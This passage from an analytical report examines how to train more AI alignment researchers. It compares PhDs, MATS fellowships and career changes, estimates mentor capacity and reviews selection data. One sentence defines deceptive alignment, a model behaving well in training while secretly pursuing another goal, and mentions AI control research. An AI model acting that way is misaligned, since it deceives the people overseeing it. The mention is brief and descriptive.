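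Most of these writers disagree less than their titles suggest. Gleave says he is not arguing that most people contributing to AI safety should do a PhD, which he thinks is not the best preparation for most roles. He thinks research engineering on a great team teaches people to execute faster. *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, a guide from outside the safety field, rates three or four years in such a job as often more relevant than a four-year PhD, especially where access to large computing clusters is decisive. Chughtai writes mainly for people who have finished a program like MATS and have no firm plans. Wehner accepts that a PhD may be reasonable for someone who has tried and failed to get a job in safety. Kidd, in the Cognitive Revolution interview, calls staying in academia a strong option for many people, partly because fellows with research experience do much better at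 MATS.

Whether to do a PhD depends mostly on what else the person could do. Someone with an offer of a well-supervised research job should take it. Someone without one should probably apply for PhDs anyway, since applying takes little effort and they don't have to decide until September. If they expect powerful AI by 2030, they should choose a supervisor who will let them work on alignment from the first year, even if another university's degree is more prestigious.

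For a donor, a further advantage of PhDs is that they mostly use professors' time, while fellowships draw on a small group of alignment researchers. Wehner points out that a safety-minded PhD student may also take a place that would otherwise go to someone with no interest in safety, whereas a job at a safety organization would have gone to another safety-minded person anyway. Professors' time adds to mentor capacity only if they can supervise alignment research well, and the first section identifies few universities that clearly offer this.

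### Professors, postdocs and senior engineers

The quickest way to add experienced alignment researchers is to recruit people who already have research experience. According to *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026), between roughly 1,100 and a few thousand people work on existential risks from AI. In 2024 alone, American universities awarded more computer science doctorates than the lower figure. If 5% of those graduates moved into alignment, the field would gain 89 people who had already completed their 5.7 years of training, more than two thirds of the 126 offers MATS made for its summer 2026 cohort.

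How much these people still have to learn depends on which skills they lack. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that programmers can often tell within minutes or hours whether their code works, while researchers may wait months to learn whether a project was a good idea. Coding is therefore much faster to learn than research taste.

A senior software engineer can already work in a codebase that hundreds of people share, a skill Nanda considers hard to learn outside a tech company. He expects it to stay useful for longer than simpler programming skills as coding agents improve. But the engineer still has to learn to explore a vague question, doubt a pleasing result and abandon a weak project. Feedback on these skills is slow, so even an excellent engineer may need a mentor for a year or more.

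Postdocs and professors have chosen projects and watched some of them fail, and many have supervised students. But they developed their research taste in another field, and they may not know which questions matter in alignment or why. Kidd gives the example of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. An applicant who had never heard of it could struggle to join a group working on AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they are untrustworthy. The gap would probably matter less in interpretability. Kidd also thinks younger people may have an advantage with the newest AI tools because they use them constantly.

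*A proposed strategy* suggests that experienced professionals could learn enough about AI safety from perhaps a week of reading and a weekend workshop. That seems optimistic for researchers, since the 2024 MATS interviews suggested that technically strong outsiders need six months or more of study. But the proposal is largely about communications, operations and management, where a newcomer can do good work with a basic grasp of the subject. A machine learning professor would probably need more than a week of reading but less than six months of study, because she already knows how to run an experiment.

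Reliable figures for how long mid-career moves take are scarce, and the best-documented cases involve unusual people. Nicholas Carlini was already well known for breaking the defenses of machine learning systems. By January 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution, he was working at Anthropic and mentoring for MATS. His case shows that someone with the right background can become a mentor without first being a trainee.

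The dates of Nanda's own career are better documented, though he was not mid-career. According to 80,000 Hours, he joined DeepMind's interpretability team in 2022, after a period of independent work that included a highly rated paper at a top machine learning conference. The team's lead stepped down a few months later and Nanda took over. By September 2025 he was leading about eight people and had supervised around 50 junior researchers over four years. Nanda thinks he got lucky with the independent work and doesn't recommend it to everyone. Kidd calls him a prodigy, so his timetable is closer to the minimum than to the average.

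### Why fellowships often don't fit

Fellowships are a poor deal for many people with established careers. According to *A proposed strategy*, they have to quit a job, take a large pay cut and join a three-month program with no promise of work afterwards. In the small MATS follow-up survey from 2024, only about three in five respondents had full-time safety jobs. A parent with a mortgage could reasonably decline to take that risk, though it may suit a recent graduate with few expenses.

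The program's content can also be a poor fit for a professor. A fellow leaves with a paper and a reference from a respected mentor, but a professor already has plenty of papers. She needs to learn which alignment problems are worth her time and to find a few colleagues who will argue with her about them. She would not need much of what a research manager does for a novice. The MATS residency would suit her better, but most MATS places are for people earlier in their careers.

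MATS fellows are mostly young. Kidd says their median age is 27, about 20% have no bachelor's degree yet, and about 15% already have a PhD. MATS also takes older people, including someone in a recent cohort who was around 55 or 60. Without applicants' ages, it is impossible to tell how much the fellows' youth reflects who applies and how much it reflects who gets in.

Recruiting experienced people on their track records could shorten the process. The organizers of the Praxis event looked up the best competitive debaters of the past decade and invited them directly. The debaters did some reading and attended two days of talks, and those who were interested then got help with applications. *A proposed strategy* suggests doing the same for mathematicians and physicists, followed by a grant to cover the move. Organizers can judge candidates by their published work or prizes instead of making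 them wait months for a selection round. The method is promising but unproven, because the post gives no count of debaters who have since taken jobs in the field.

Some readers of the proposal were skeptical. One thought that difficulty of entry is a useful filter for commitment, but conceded that family obligations also stop some committed people. Similarly, a fellowship that requires a large pay cut selects partly for motivation and partly for savings, and organizers can't easily tell the two apart.

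Work trials would help with part of this. Kidd says applicants to Nanda's MATS stream spend ten hours on a small interpretability project and then present their findings. An engineer can do that over two weekends and learn whether she likes research before deciding whether to leave her job. If the trial goes well, a company could hire her directly, though hiring takes at least a couple of months at Google DeepMind.

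### The routes compared

The table below compares five routes. M marks figures based on records or surveys, S marks a program's schedule or one person's account, and E marks estimates. Times for fellowships and PhDs run from the application deadline, and times for people who move straight into alignment work run from the first day of study. None include the preparation that makes someone a strong candidate.

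The PhD estimates assume one hour of supervision a week for 45 weeks a year, or about 250 hours over a full US degree. Nanda spends an hour and a half a week with each pair of MATS fellows, or nine hours per fellow over a 12-week program. The fellowship's upper figure assumes that he continues at this rate through a year-long extension. The engineer's row assumes six months of study, a few months of job hunting, and then an hour a week with a manager.

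| Route | First output | Independent work | Able to supervise | Cost before independent work | Mentor time before independent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship | about 14 months (M) | 14–20 months (E) | 2.5–5 years (E) | 9–15 months of funding (S) | 9 hours in the main phase (S), 10–50 in all (E) |
| US PhD | 21–33 months (E) | 4–6 years (E) | 6–9 years (E) | 3–5 years of stipend (E); 87.3% of graduates had tuition remission (M) | 135–225 hours (E) |
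| European PhD, after a master's | 21–33 months (E) | 3–4 years (E) | 4–7 years (E) | 2–3 years of stipend or salary (E) | 90–135 hours (E) |
| Machine learning postdoc or professor | 4–9 months (E) | 9–18 months (E) | 1–2 years (E) | 9–18 months of salary (E) | 10–25 hours (E) |
| Senior software engineer | 12–18 months (E) | 2–3 years (E) | 3–5 years (E) | about 6 months of savings or a grant, then a salary (E) | 50–100 hours (E) |

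## What mentors do and how many people each can supervise

The nine hours that Nanda spends on each MATS fellow cover only scheduled meetings. Mentors also choose their fellows, help them settle on a question, read results between meetings, edit drafts and later vouch for them to employers. For a 12-week project, all this probably comes to around 40 hours, though several parts of that estimate are guesses.

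### One project, from selection to reference

MATS staff screen applicants first, and mentors then choose among those who remain. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, some mentors took a third of their applicants and others about one in forty. One mentor, who knew some applicants personally, scored everyone in a spreadsheet to be fair, but found that this took a lot of time for little benefit. Nanda put 30 people through about a month of remote training and a research sprint, then picked ten. This took far more of his time than interviews would have, but the 20 people he turned down also got some training.

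Mentors and fellows then need a research question. MATS's *Summer 2026*, a guide for that cohort's applicants, describes several ways to find one. In the "megastream", a group of mentors who share an application, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects at the start. Fellows get about a week to try some out and state their preferences, and whoever pitched a project usually becomes its main mentor. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of when people can justifiably trust AI systems, talks through his current research with fellows and aims to settle on a topic by the second week. A group building cybersecurity benchmarks assigns the direction and lets the fellow decide how to pursue it. Assigning a project saves the mentor some hours of discussion, but the fellow gets less practice at choosing one.

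MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor. It said the same for summer 2025, and warned that mentors vary considerably in their availability and in how closely they follow the details. Some offer much more than an hour. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that tries to explain neural networks mathematically, says two or three hours a week is not uncommon. Demski's default each week is an hour alone with each fellow plus a two-hour group meeting. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind schedules a one-hour group meeting each week and adds other meetings when something comes up. With three fellows each, Demski would spend five hours a week in scheduled meetings and Conmy would spend one.

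Between meetings, fellows post results and questions on Slack. The mentor looks at a plot, asks whether it could have a more mundane explanation, and suggests what to run next. Fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort reported that their mentor spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, twice the promised minimum. The mean was three hours, so a few fellows got much more than the median. These figures overstate the time mentors spent per fellow, because three fellows in the same one-hour meeting would each report an hour.

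Good data on the remaining tasks are hard to find. Editing a first paper can easily take a full day, since beginners tend to bury the main result and claim too much for it. Mentors also influence what happens next, because MATS gives their endorsements a lot of weight when it decides who gets an extension, and employers want to hear from them before hiring. References can be quick to write. MATS, for instance, sends its applicants' referees a form instead of asking for a letter.

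The table below puts rough hours on each task for one fellow in a 12-week program.

| Task | Mentor hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the fellow | 3 | estimate |
| Choosing the question | 3 | estimate |
| Weekly meetings | 12 | MATS's promised minimum |
| Messages and reading results | 12 | brings the weekly total to the two hours that the median fellow reported |
| Editing the paper | 8 | estimate |
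| Endorsements and references | 2 | estimate |
| Total | 40 | |

The total could easily be off by half. Three hours of meetings a week would raise it to 64 hours. A mentor who meets three fellows together and gives each a ready-made project might spend about 29 hours on each. An extension would add more hours, though mentors meet fellows less often during that period.

SPAR, the part-time remote program, asks mentors for a similar amount of time. For its spring 2026 round, it wanted them to commit 2 to 10 hours a week for three months, or about 26 to 130 hours per project. For another round, it expected most mentors to spend 2 to 15 hours a week, depending partly on how many people they took on.

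### The capacity formula

Mentor capacity, the number of trainees that the available mentors can supervise in a year at a given quality, follows from four numbers:

trainees per year = mentors × share willing × mentoring hours each gives per year ÷ hours per trainee

Suppose 200 people can supervise alignment research and half are willing to mentor this year. If each mentor gives 100 hours, the total is 10,000 hours. At 40 hours per trainee, that is enough for 250 trainees.

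Doubling any of the first three numbers would double the result, and so would halving the hours per trainee, but some of these are much easier to change than others. Say a donor wants 500 trainees next year instead of 250. Finding another 200 people who can supervise within a year is close to impossible, since a new MATS fellow probably needs two and a half to five years to become one. Persuading every existing supervisor to mentor would be enough, but some have no interest in it and others would be bad at it. The 100 willing mentors could also give 200 hours each instead of 100. That would take each of them another two and a half weeks of work a year, which is a lot to ask but possible if their employers agree.

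The donor could also cut the hours per trainee. At the promised minimum of 12 hours, the same mentors could take 833 people. That is more than three times as many, but each would get much less help, so an estimate of mentor capacity means little without the hours each trainee gets.

In this example, training is limited for the next year or two by the hours that willing mentors give. Over a longer period, it is limited by the number of people who can supervise, because each can give only so many hours before their own research stops.

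The formula can also be used to check how much mentoring fellows get. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring needs, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Giving each of them 40 hours would take 80,000 to 100,000 mentor hours, or 800 to 1,000 mentors at 100 hours apiece. But the low estimate for everyone working on existential risks from AI, including people who do no research, is only about 1,100. Most fellows therefore probably get well under 40 hours, or are mentored by people who are fairly new themselves. If each fellow got 12 hours, 240 to 300 mentors would be enough.

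Newer mentors are certainly part of the explanation. SPAR typically accepts mentors with the research experience of a late PhD student or a MATS fellow, and it doesn't require them to have mentored before. Someone who finishes a fellowship in August can be mentoring by February. Many of these mentors will be good at helping a beginner run experiments, but few could yet set a research direction for someone else.

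### When mentors are not the limit

The formula gives the number of people mentors could take on. Programs may train fewer if they lack money for places or can't find enough applicants they want.

For the winter 2024–25 MATS cohort, 87 researchers offered to mentor a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have only 80 places. With more funding, it could have added fellows without finding new mentors. MATS had also been short of money the year before, when it gave most mentors fewer fellows than they asked for.

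This is good evidence that people have time to mentor, but the 223 includes places with mentors whom MATS might not have wanted at any budget. Twelve outside advisors rated the would-be mentors. MATS accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10 and some of those between 5 and 7, partly to keep a range of research topics. It set these cutoffs partly to fit the 80 places, so they don't show how many of the mentors it turned down would have been good enough. At MATS's standard, the field could probably have supervised somewhere between 80 and 223 fellows in that cohort.

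The surplus of volunteers has continued. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 people applied to mentor that summer, and MATS used 57.

Applicants can also be the limit. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, even though many also accept under 3% of applicants. The figures come from the writer's unpublished research, so they are hard to check. If they are right, some mentors who were ready to take a fellow did not get one. The programs may have had good reasons for leaving places empty, but reviewers with thousands of applications spend little time on each and probably miss people a mentor would have gladly taken.

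### How many trainees each mentor has

MATS has far more mentors per fellow than it used to. Its first full-scale program had only seven mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*.

| MATS cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The nearly one-to-one ratio of fellows to mentors in the last row understates how many people each mentor helps. Many projects now have a main mentor and one or more co-mentors, and some co-mentors are as involved as the main one. If every fellow had two mentors, the 120 fellows would make 240 pairings, and the average mentor would help 2.4 people.

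The average number of fellows per mentor also understates the size of the typical fellow's group. If three mentors have one, one and four fellows, the average is two, but four of the six fellows are in a group of four. The median MATS fellow was in a group of two in summer 2024 and a group of three in winter 2024–25. The winter figures were provisional, and MATS counted two people mentoring together as one mentor, so some of those groups had more help than their size suggests.

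Company managers supervise many more people. Kidd said in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution that managers at OpenAI have 10 to 20 people each and that he believed one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. He was speaking from memory about other organizations, so the numbers are approximate.

A mentor can struggle with four trainees even though a manager can handle 18 people, because trainees need closer supervision. The people who report to a manager have usually shown that they can do the work. They need to know the team's priorities and have someone settle disputes and review their performance, but most weeks they can work on their own. At half an hour each, they would take nine hours of the manager's week. A trainee is still learning to tell a good experiment from a bad one, so somebody has to look closely at the actual results. If that took two hours per trainee,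 supervising 18 would take 36 hours a week and leave almost no time for anything else.

The manager also may not be the one doing the teaching. Kidd mentions that Google partly separates managing staff from guiding research. In a large team without a formal split, a new hire will often learn most from a nearby colleague who has been there a year longer. The number of direct reports a manager has is therefore a poor measure of how many beginners a company can train. If anything, a manager with 18 reports is a poor candidate to mentor at MATS, because those nine hours have to come out of the same work week.

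Kidd thinks the large teams explain why companies are so picky. He says a fast-growing organization considers whether each candidate is worth the extra management and whether they could soon do some of the managing themselves.

### What employers say about supervision

MATS reached a similar conclusion from 23 interviews in late 2025. John Teichman conducted and analyzed all of them and wrote the report. He spoke to team leads, founders, hiring managers and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, startups, think tanks and government bodies. MATS chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field. Most interviews were about technical research, with fewer about governance.

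The interviewees described a shortage of senior people who can supervise. An organization may have money to hire, but each senior researcher can only mentor a few juniors before the quality drops, and growing too fast can overwhelm existing staff. So organizations look for people who need very little supervision, ideally people who can set their own research agenda and contribute straight away. This is hard on beginners, who need supervision before they can show that they work well independently.

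MATS calls the report a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study. The report doesn't say how many interviewees named supervision as their main problem, or how many juniors one person can supervise before quality starts to fall. One person did both the interviews and the analysis, so it is hard to know whether someone else would have reached the same conclusions.

MATS also has an interest in this finding. Employers who can't train beginners need programs that do, and MATS runs the best-known one and ends the report by asking for donations. Employers, too, have a reason to cite a lack of time, since it is kinder than telling applicants they don't seem good enough. These incentives don't make the finding wrong. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that research by BlueDot suggests the same thing, though BlueDot also trains newcomers.

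A shortage of supervisors is not always what limits growth. Some large organizations told MATS that they clearly had capacity to take more people but that internal headcount limits stopped them. Kidd says Anthropic's alignment science team has been tripling in size every year. At that rate, at least two thirds of its members have been there less than a year. Anthropic can grow this quickly partly because it hires people who need little help.

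Taking on a fellow is a much smaller commitment than hiring an employee, which is probably why the interviews seem to conflict with the 115 people who wanted to mentor for MATS in summer 2025. A mentor who takes a fellow signs up for perhaps 40 hours, MATS pays the stipend and handles the logistics, and a disappointing fellow leaves after three months. An employer who hires a beginner takes on a salary and an unknown amount of supervision with no end date. A researcher can therefore reasonably take a fellow in June and refuse to hire someone equally inexperienced in September. If that is right, the shortage of supervision is worst just after a fellowship, when people have a first output but can't yet work independently.

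### Does quality fall as mentors take on more people?

The MATS interviewees assume that more mentor time helps, and it would be strange if an hour of a good mentor's time had no value, but the direct evidence is thin. In its survey of 72 alumni, MATS found that the less valuable mentors generally had very little time for their fellows or less experience of mentoring, while the most valuable had plenty of both. MATS did not publish the mentors' hours or separate the effect of time from that of experience, so we can't tell whether an inexperienced mentor with lots of time is better than a busy expert. The ratings also reflect how useful the mentors felt to alumni, which may not match what the alumni went on to achieve. Mentorship was the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value for 72% of alumni, and peers were for 82%.

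Fellows from the winter 2023–24 cohort made similar comments. One reported getting almost no help on the project, and by the end, meetings with the fellow's remote mentor had dropped to one a week, lasting 20 to 30 minutes. Another wished her mentor had had more time for her but found the time she did get extremely valuable.

Studies of other sciences cover many more people over much longer careers. Their data come from academic family trees and citation records, which show how many students a mentor had but not how many hours each one got.

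Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, compiled records on 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They defined a trainee's group as everyone the same mentor trained within five years before or after the trainee's graduation. For each graduation year, they compared the quarter of trainees from the largest groups with the quarter from the smallest. Trainees counted as having "survived" in academia if they trained at least one student of their own in the next 25 years.

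By the 1990s, trainees from big groups were 30% to 40% less likely to survive than those from small groups. But among the survivors, those from big groups had more students and more citations. One possible explanation is that trainees compete for the mentor's attention, a few get it and do very well, and the rest leave. Alternatively, big groups may take more of the students who were never likely to stay, or people from famous laboratories may get better offers from industry. Xing and colleagues used statistical matching to make the groups more alike, but matching can adjust only for differences recorded in the data.

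Xing and colleagues count researchers as surviving if they go on to supervise others, which is useful here because it comes close to measuring this field's scarcest skill. The definition fits poorly in one way, since a chemist who left for a company would usually count as a dropout, while an alignment researcher who joins Anthropic has not left the field. Xing and colleagues got similar results when they defined survival as still publishing ten years on, but that also misses a lot of industrial work.

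Even if crowding caused the whole difference, large groups might still be better for the field. Suppose trainees in a big group are 35% less likely to become mentors. A mentor with three trainees, each with a 40% chance, would produce 1.2 future mentors on average. With nine trainees at 26%, the same mentor would produce 2.3. The big group produces more future mentors as long as it is more than about one and a half times the size of the small one. A donor who wants more mentors in ten years might therefore prefer the big group, even though each trainee would rather be in the small one.

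The evidence from mathematics is weaker. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. It compared the real record of who trained whom with randomly shuffled versions, which gave the numbers expected by chance. Students of mentors who trained fewer than three people over their careers went on to train 37% more people than expected. Among students of mentors who trained ten or more, those from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29% more people than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer.

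Malmgren and colleagues suggest, but do not establish, that students benefit when their mentor trains few people and that successful professors neglect their later students. They also suggest that students who want to train others may choose a prolific mentor early in that mentor's career, while less ambitious students come later. More importantly for the capacity formula, they counted a mentor's students over a lifetime. A professor who trains ten people in 40 years may never have more than two at once. Prolific mentors' early students also did well, so a high total does not by itself harm students.

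The best evidence that mentors affect their students at all comes from the Nazi government's dismissal of about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) looked at what happened to mathematics students in Germany after the dismissals. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematics professors, while many other departments lost none. It is normally hard to tell what professors contribute because the best students go to the best professors, but these dismissals had nothing to do with how good the students were.

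Waldinger measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors. He estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points. On average, 24% of students published in a top journal and 19% became full professors.

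These results reflect how good the professors were and reveal little about the effect of their workload. At Göttingen, the dismissals affected both, since students lost famous teachers and the remaining seven professors had to cover for ten others. A few departments come closer to showing the effect of workload alone. Aachen lost three of its seven professors and Kiel two of its five, but average quality rose at both because the professors who stayed had more citations. If overloaded supervisors harm students, students there should have done worse despite the higher average. But each department had so few students that the comparison could only be suggestive.

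Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reported that Waldinger had concluded "big is beautiful" in PhD supervision. This need not conflict with what Xing and colleagues found, because his conclusion was about big departments and theirs was about big groups. Göttingen was the largest mathematics department in Germany and one of the best, and its students could learn from 17 professors. A student who shares one mentor with 16 others is in a much worse position. For alignment, this suggests that trainees may do well in a large community with many experienced people, even if their own mentor is busy.

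Together, the studies support choosing mentors carefully more strongly than they support any particular limit on numbers. Crowding probably does some harm, but nobody has shown how many fellows a mentor can take before the mentoring gets noticeably worse. A program could find out fairly easily. MATS already asks fellows how much time their mentor spends with them and tracks who publishes, so it could compare the two, ideally after randomly assigning fewer or more fellows to mentors willing to take either number.

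### What mentors get in return

Mentors get help with their research, and many of them enjoy mentoring. These benefits, which the formula has so far left out, help explain why 115 people applied to mentor for one summer.

A fellow works about 480 hours in a 12-week program. If the mentor spends 40 hours, the fellow works 12 hours for each hour of mentoring. The mentor's research loses nothing overall if an hour of the fellow's work advances it as much as five minutes of the mentor's own work would. That seems a low bar for someone who beat about twenty other applicants, but the calculation assumes that the fellow works on something the mentor wanted done. Fellows who choose their own topic may learn more but help the mentor less.

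Mentors' accounts are mixed. One said that a project on testing interpretability methods would not have happened without the MATS fellows who were carrying it out. But in the winter 2023–24 cohort, 95% of mentors said that taking on another fellow would slow their own projects, and 20% said it would take time from their other fellows. Far fewer mentors than expected felt that the program had advanced their research agenda. MATS attributed this to first-time mentors hoping for more than anyone can do in ten weeks.

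Mentors also get practice at managing people, which may matter more in the long run. SPAR advertises this to prospective mentors. One MATS mentor from that winter guessed that the program had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months. They planned to take two or three interns the following summer, but without MATS they might have felt confident with only one or two. They also thought this experience was worth more than the research their fellows produced.

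That is one person's guess, but it affects how to count mentors' hours. An experienced mentor who takes an eighth fellow gives up research time and learns little about mentoring. A recent fellow who takes on a first trainee will probably mentor less well, which is worse for the trainee, but the field may get another capable mentor a year or two sooner. MATS already faces this choice when it allocates places, and has at times considered giving a new mentor one fellow instead of giving an experienced mentor an eighth.

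## Ways to train more people with the same mentors

In the earlier example, 100 mentors gave a total of 10,000 hours and trained 250 people at 40 hours each. To get more out of those hours, some programs pass part of the mentor's work to people who are easier to find. Others try to avoid spending 40 hours on someone who won't stay in research, or recruit mentors the field isn't using yet. Most of the evidence comes from MATS, which seems to publish more about how it works than other programs do.

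### Research managers

A research manager takes over the parts of supervision that don't need an expert in the topic. MATS first tried this in autumn 2023 with fellows mentored by Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher. A staff member met each fellow weekly, asked how the project was going and what was holding it up, and sent Perez a summary. Perez said the notes provided almost all the value of his own individual check-ins. ERA also split supervision between mentors and research managers in 2023.

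MATS then offered the service widely in its winter 2023–24 program. The median mentor reported gaining four productive hours over ten weeks and valued the service at $3,000. The averages were about nine hours and $5,900, because a few mentors gained much more than the rest. Only about 15 mentors answered, and newer figures are hard to find.

Four hours per mentor is a small saving. That cohort had 63 fellows and 23 mentors, so the saving was about an hour and a half per fellow. In the example, cutting mentor time from 40 hours per person to 38.5 would let the same mentors train 260 people instead of 250.

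Managers may save mentors more time now. According to *What I like about MATS and research management*, a post by a member of the London staff, mentors and fellows meet for 30 minutes a week by default and discuss only the research. The manager helps with everything else, including deadlines, conflicts, career plans and sleep. MATS tells applicants to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, so practice probably varies. If a manager let a mentor halve a weekly one-hour meeting, the mentor would save six hours over 12 weeks, and the number of trainees in the example would rise to 294. But the fellow would also lose half their scheduled time with the mentor, which is worthwhile only if the manager can give the help the fellow would have received in that time.

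A manager can also increase the demands on a mentor. In that winter's program, one mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after a manager passed on the fellows' feedback. The fellows probably benefited, but individual meetings usually take more of the mentor's time.

In *About my Job*, a MATS research manager in London describes meeting each fellow for about 30 minutes a week and spending roughly another hour on follow-up, such as commenting on drafts and tidying notes for the mentor. At that rate, ten fellows take 15 hours a week. MATS's job advertisement *Senior Research Manager* (2026) describes teams of three or four managers for roughly 20 to 64 fellows, or between 5 and 21 fellows per manager. *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, a job advertisement from the AI governance institute GovAI, assigns one manager around 15 fellows per cohort.

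The salary for a research manager in Berkeley is $130,000 to $180,000, according to MATS's *Research Manager* (2026). If a manager on $155,000 supports ten fellows in each of three cohorts a year, the salary comes to about $5,200 per fellow. Each hour of mentor time saved then costs about $860 if the manager saves six hours per fellow, and more than $3,400 if the manager saves only an hour and a half. In winter 2023–24, mentors who reported gaining time valued it at $690 an hour on average.

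The mentor time saved therefore probably doesn't justify the salary by itself, but fellows benefit too. The median fellow that winter reported gaining ten productive hours and getting 10% more done. MATS later found that managers helped more in the 2024 extension than in the main program, largely because mentors were less involved by then.

Research managers appeal to a donor who has plenty of money but few mentors to fund, mainly because programs can hire managers quickly. MATS asks for two to five years of experience in work such as project management, people management or research. The London manager had spent ten years building software products for financial firms. But research managers are also in limited supply. MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) lists research manager capacity, funding, offices and housing among the constraints on how many fellows each mentor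 gets.

A supportive manager can also do harm. The London manager finds it hard to push back on fellows, and warns that too much support and too little criticism early on can lead to uninformative experiments. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 40% of mentors who had a research manager suggested more research experience would help the manager do the job. If the manager writes the fellow's updates to the mentor, the fellow also gets less practice explaining their own work.

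### Recent trainees as mentors

Alex Turner runs Team Shard, a MATS group in which a former fellow helps supervise newcomers. Alex Cloud joined as a fellow in summer 2024 and became a co-mentor when the next cohort started that winter. Turner meets each fellow for about 45 minutes a week and has lunch with the whole team. Fellows also meet with Cloud occasionally. Cloud later became a joint lead author of the owl paper.

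Alex Infanger, a fellow in the first cohort that Cloud co-mentored, recalls learning from Cloud how to design, code and run experiments efficiently, and how to write well. Infanger worked on a paper about removing unwanted abilities from language models. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, selected it as a spotlight in 2025.

Senior and junior mentors can divide the work because some advice takes only minutes to give but years to learn how to give. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, a 2025 call for applicants, Nanda makes this point about research taste and describes his main role as lending trainees his own taste. An experienced mentor can often see quickly that a result has a dull explanation, such as a bug. Finding the bug may take all afternoon, and a recent fellow can help with that just as well.

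Suppose the senior mentor gives each trainee 12 of the 40 hours and a recent fellow gives the other 28. The same 10,000 senior hours would then cover 833 trainees instead of 250. Recent fellows would have to supply about 23,300 hours, or 100 hours each from 233 people. MATS alone takes about 300 fellows a year, so the field could probably find that many, but only if mentoring soon after a fellowship became normal.

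Team Shard doesn't show that a senior mentor can step back this far. Turner's 45 minutes a week add up to nine hours per fellow over 12 weeks, not counting lunches, and he describes the group as giving fellows more mentoring than most groups do. Cloud's help seems to have improved the mentoring more than it reduced Turner's hours. Turner's account is also meant to attract applicants, so it features people who did well.

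Cloud went from fellow to co-mentor in less than a year, even faster than Sara Price. Arthur Conmy, once Nanda's trainee, now leads a team under Nanda at Google DeepMind and also mentors for MATS. Two more of Nanda's former trainees lead research teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. These are success stories, and reliable figures for the share of fellows who become mentors are hard to find.

The main risk is that junior mentors choose poor projects. A recent fellow may have completed only one or two projects, and may not recognize when another is unlikely to succeed. The senior mentor could limit the damage by approving the research question and reviewing the main results, which could fit within 12 hours.

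### Choosing applicants more accurately

Better selection can increase the number of trainees who become researchers, though it doesn't change how many trainees a mentor can take. If 60% of the 250 trainees in the example go on to independent work, the field gets 150 researchers, or one for every 67 mentor hours. If better selection raised the share to 75%, the field would get 188, or one for every 53 hours.

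Summer 2026 was the first time MATS reviewed all applications centrally before mentors saw them. The numbers below come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of MATS's May 2026 selection analysis.

| Stage | Applicants |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 |
| Reached the mentors | 804 |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or group of mentors | 189 |
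| Offered a place | 126 |

About 600 of the 804 advanced on the basis of a central score. For applicants to experimental projects, research skills made up half of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Language models graded the applications. Central review spared mentors from reading 1,399 applications. If a mentor would have spent 15 minutes on each, this saved 350 hours, or nearly three hours for every place offered. The earlier 40-hour estimate includes about the same amount of time for selecting a fellow.

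It is harder to tell whether the process picks the right people. The best available test compares information from the application with mentors' ratings of fellows during the program, which covered subject knowledge, how well fellows carried out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The table combines results from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, which covers a commercial coding test, and MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which covers the application as a whole.

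| Cohort | How often an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one on the coding test | Correlation between coding score and mentor rating | Variation in mentor ratings explained by the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 71% | −0.11 | 8% |
| Summer 2025 | 70% | −0.18 | 34% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 78% | 0.02 | 26% |

Applicants who coded well were more likely to get in, but mentors later rated them no higher than other fellows. The analysis recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight.

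This result could hide a real benefit of coding skill. Only fellows get mentor ratings, and those with weak coding scores usually got in because they were strong at something else. The applicants with the lowest scores, who might have struggled most, mostly weren't admitted.

The last column probably makes applications look more informative than they are. With only 55 to 67 fellows per cohort, a statistical model can match some of the ratings by chance, and it can match more of them if it has more features. MATS seems to have used five features for the first cohort and nine for the others. A standard correction for this lowers the figures to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%. On the other hand, mentors' ratings are partly random, and nothing in an application could predict that part.

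MATS concludes that applications can at best identify the people least likely to succeed, and that ranking applicants within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". If so, a quick central screen is worth having, but mentors shouldn't spend many hours choosing between strong candidates based on their applications.

Trial work should be more informative, since applicants do some of the job. Kidd describes Nanda's task as ten hours long, but in his instructions for the August 2025 round, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, researching a problem they chose. The later stages were much like those of winter 2023–24, with about 32 people in the online phase and about eight going on to work with him.

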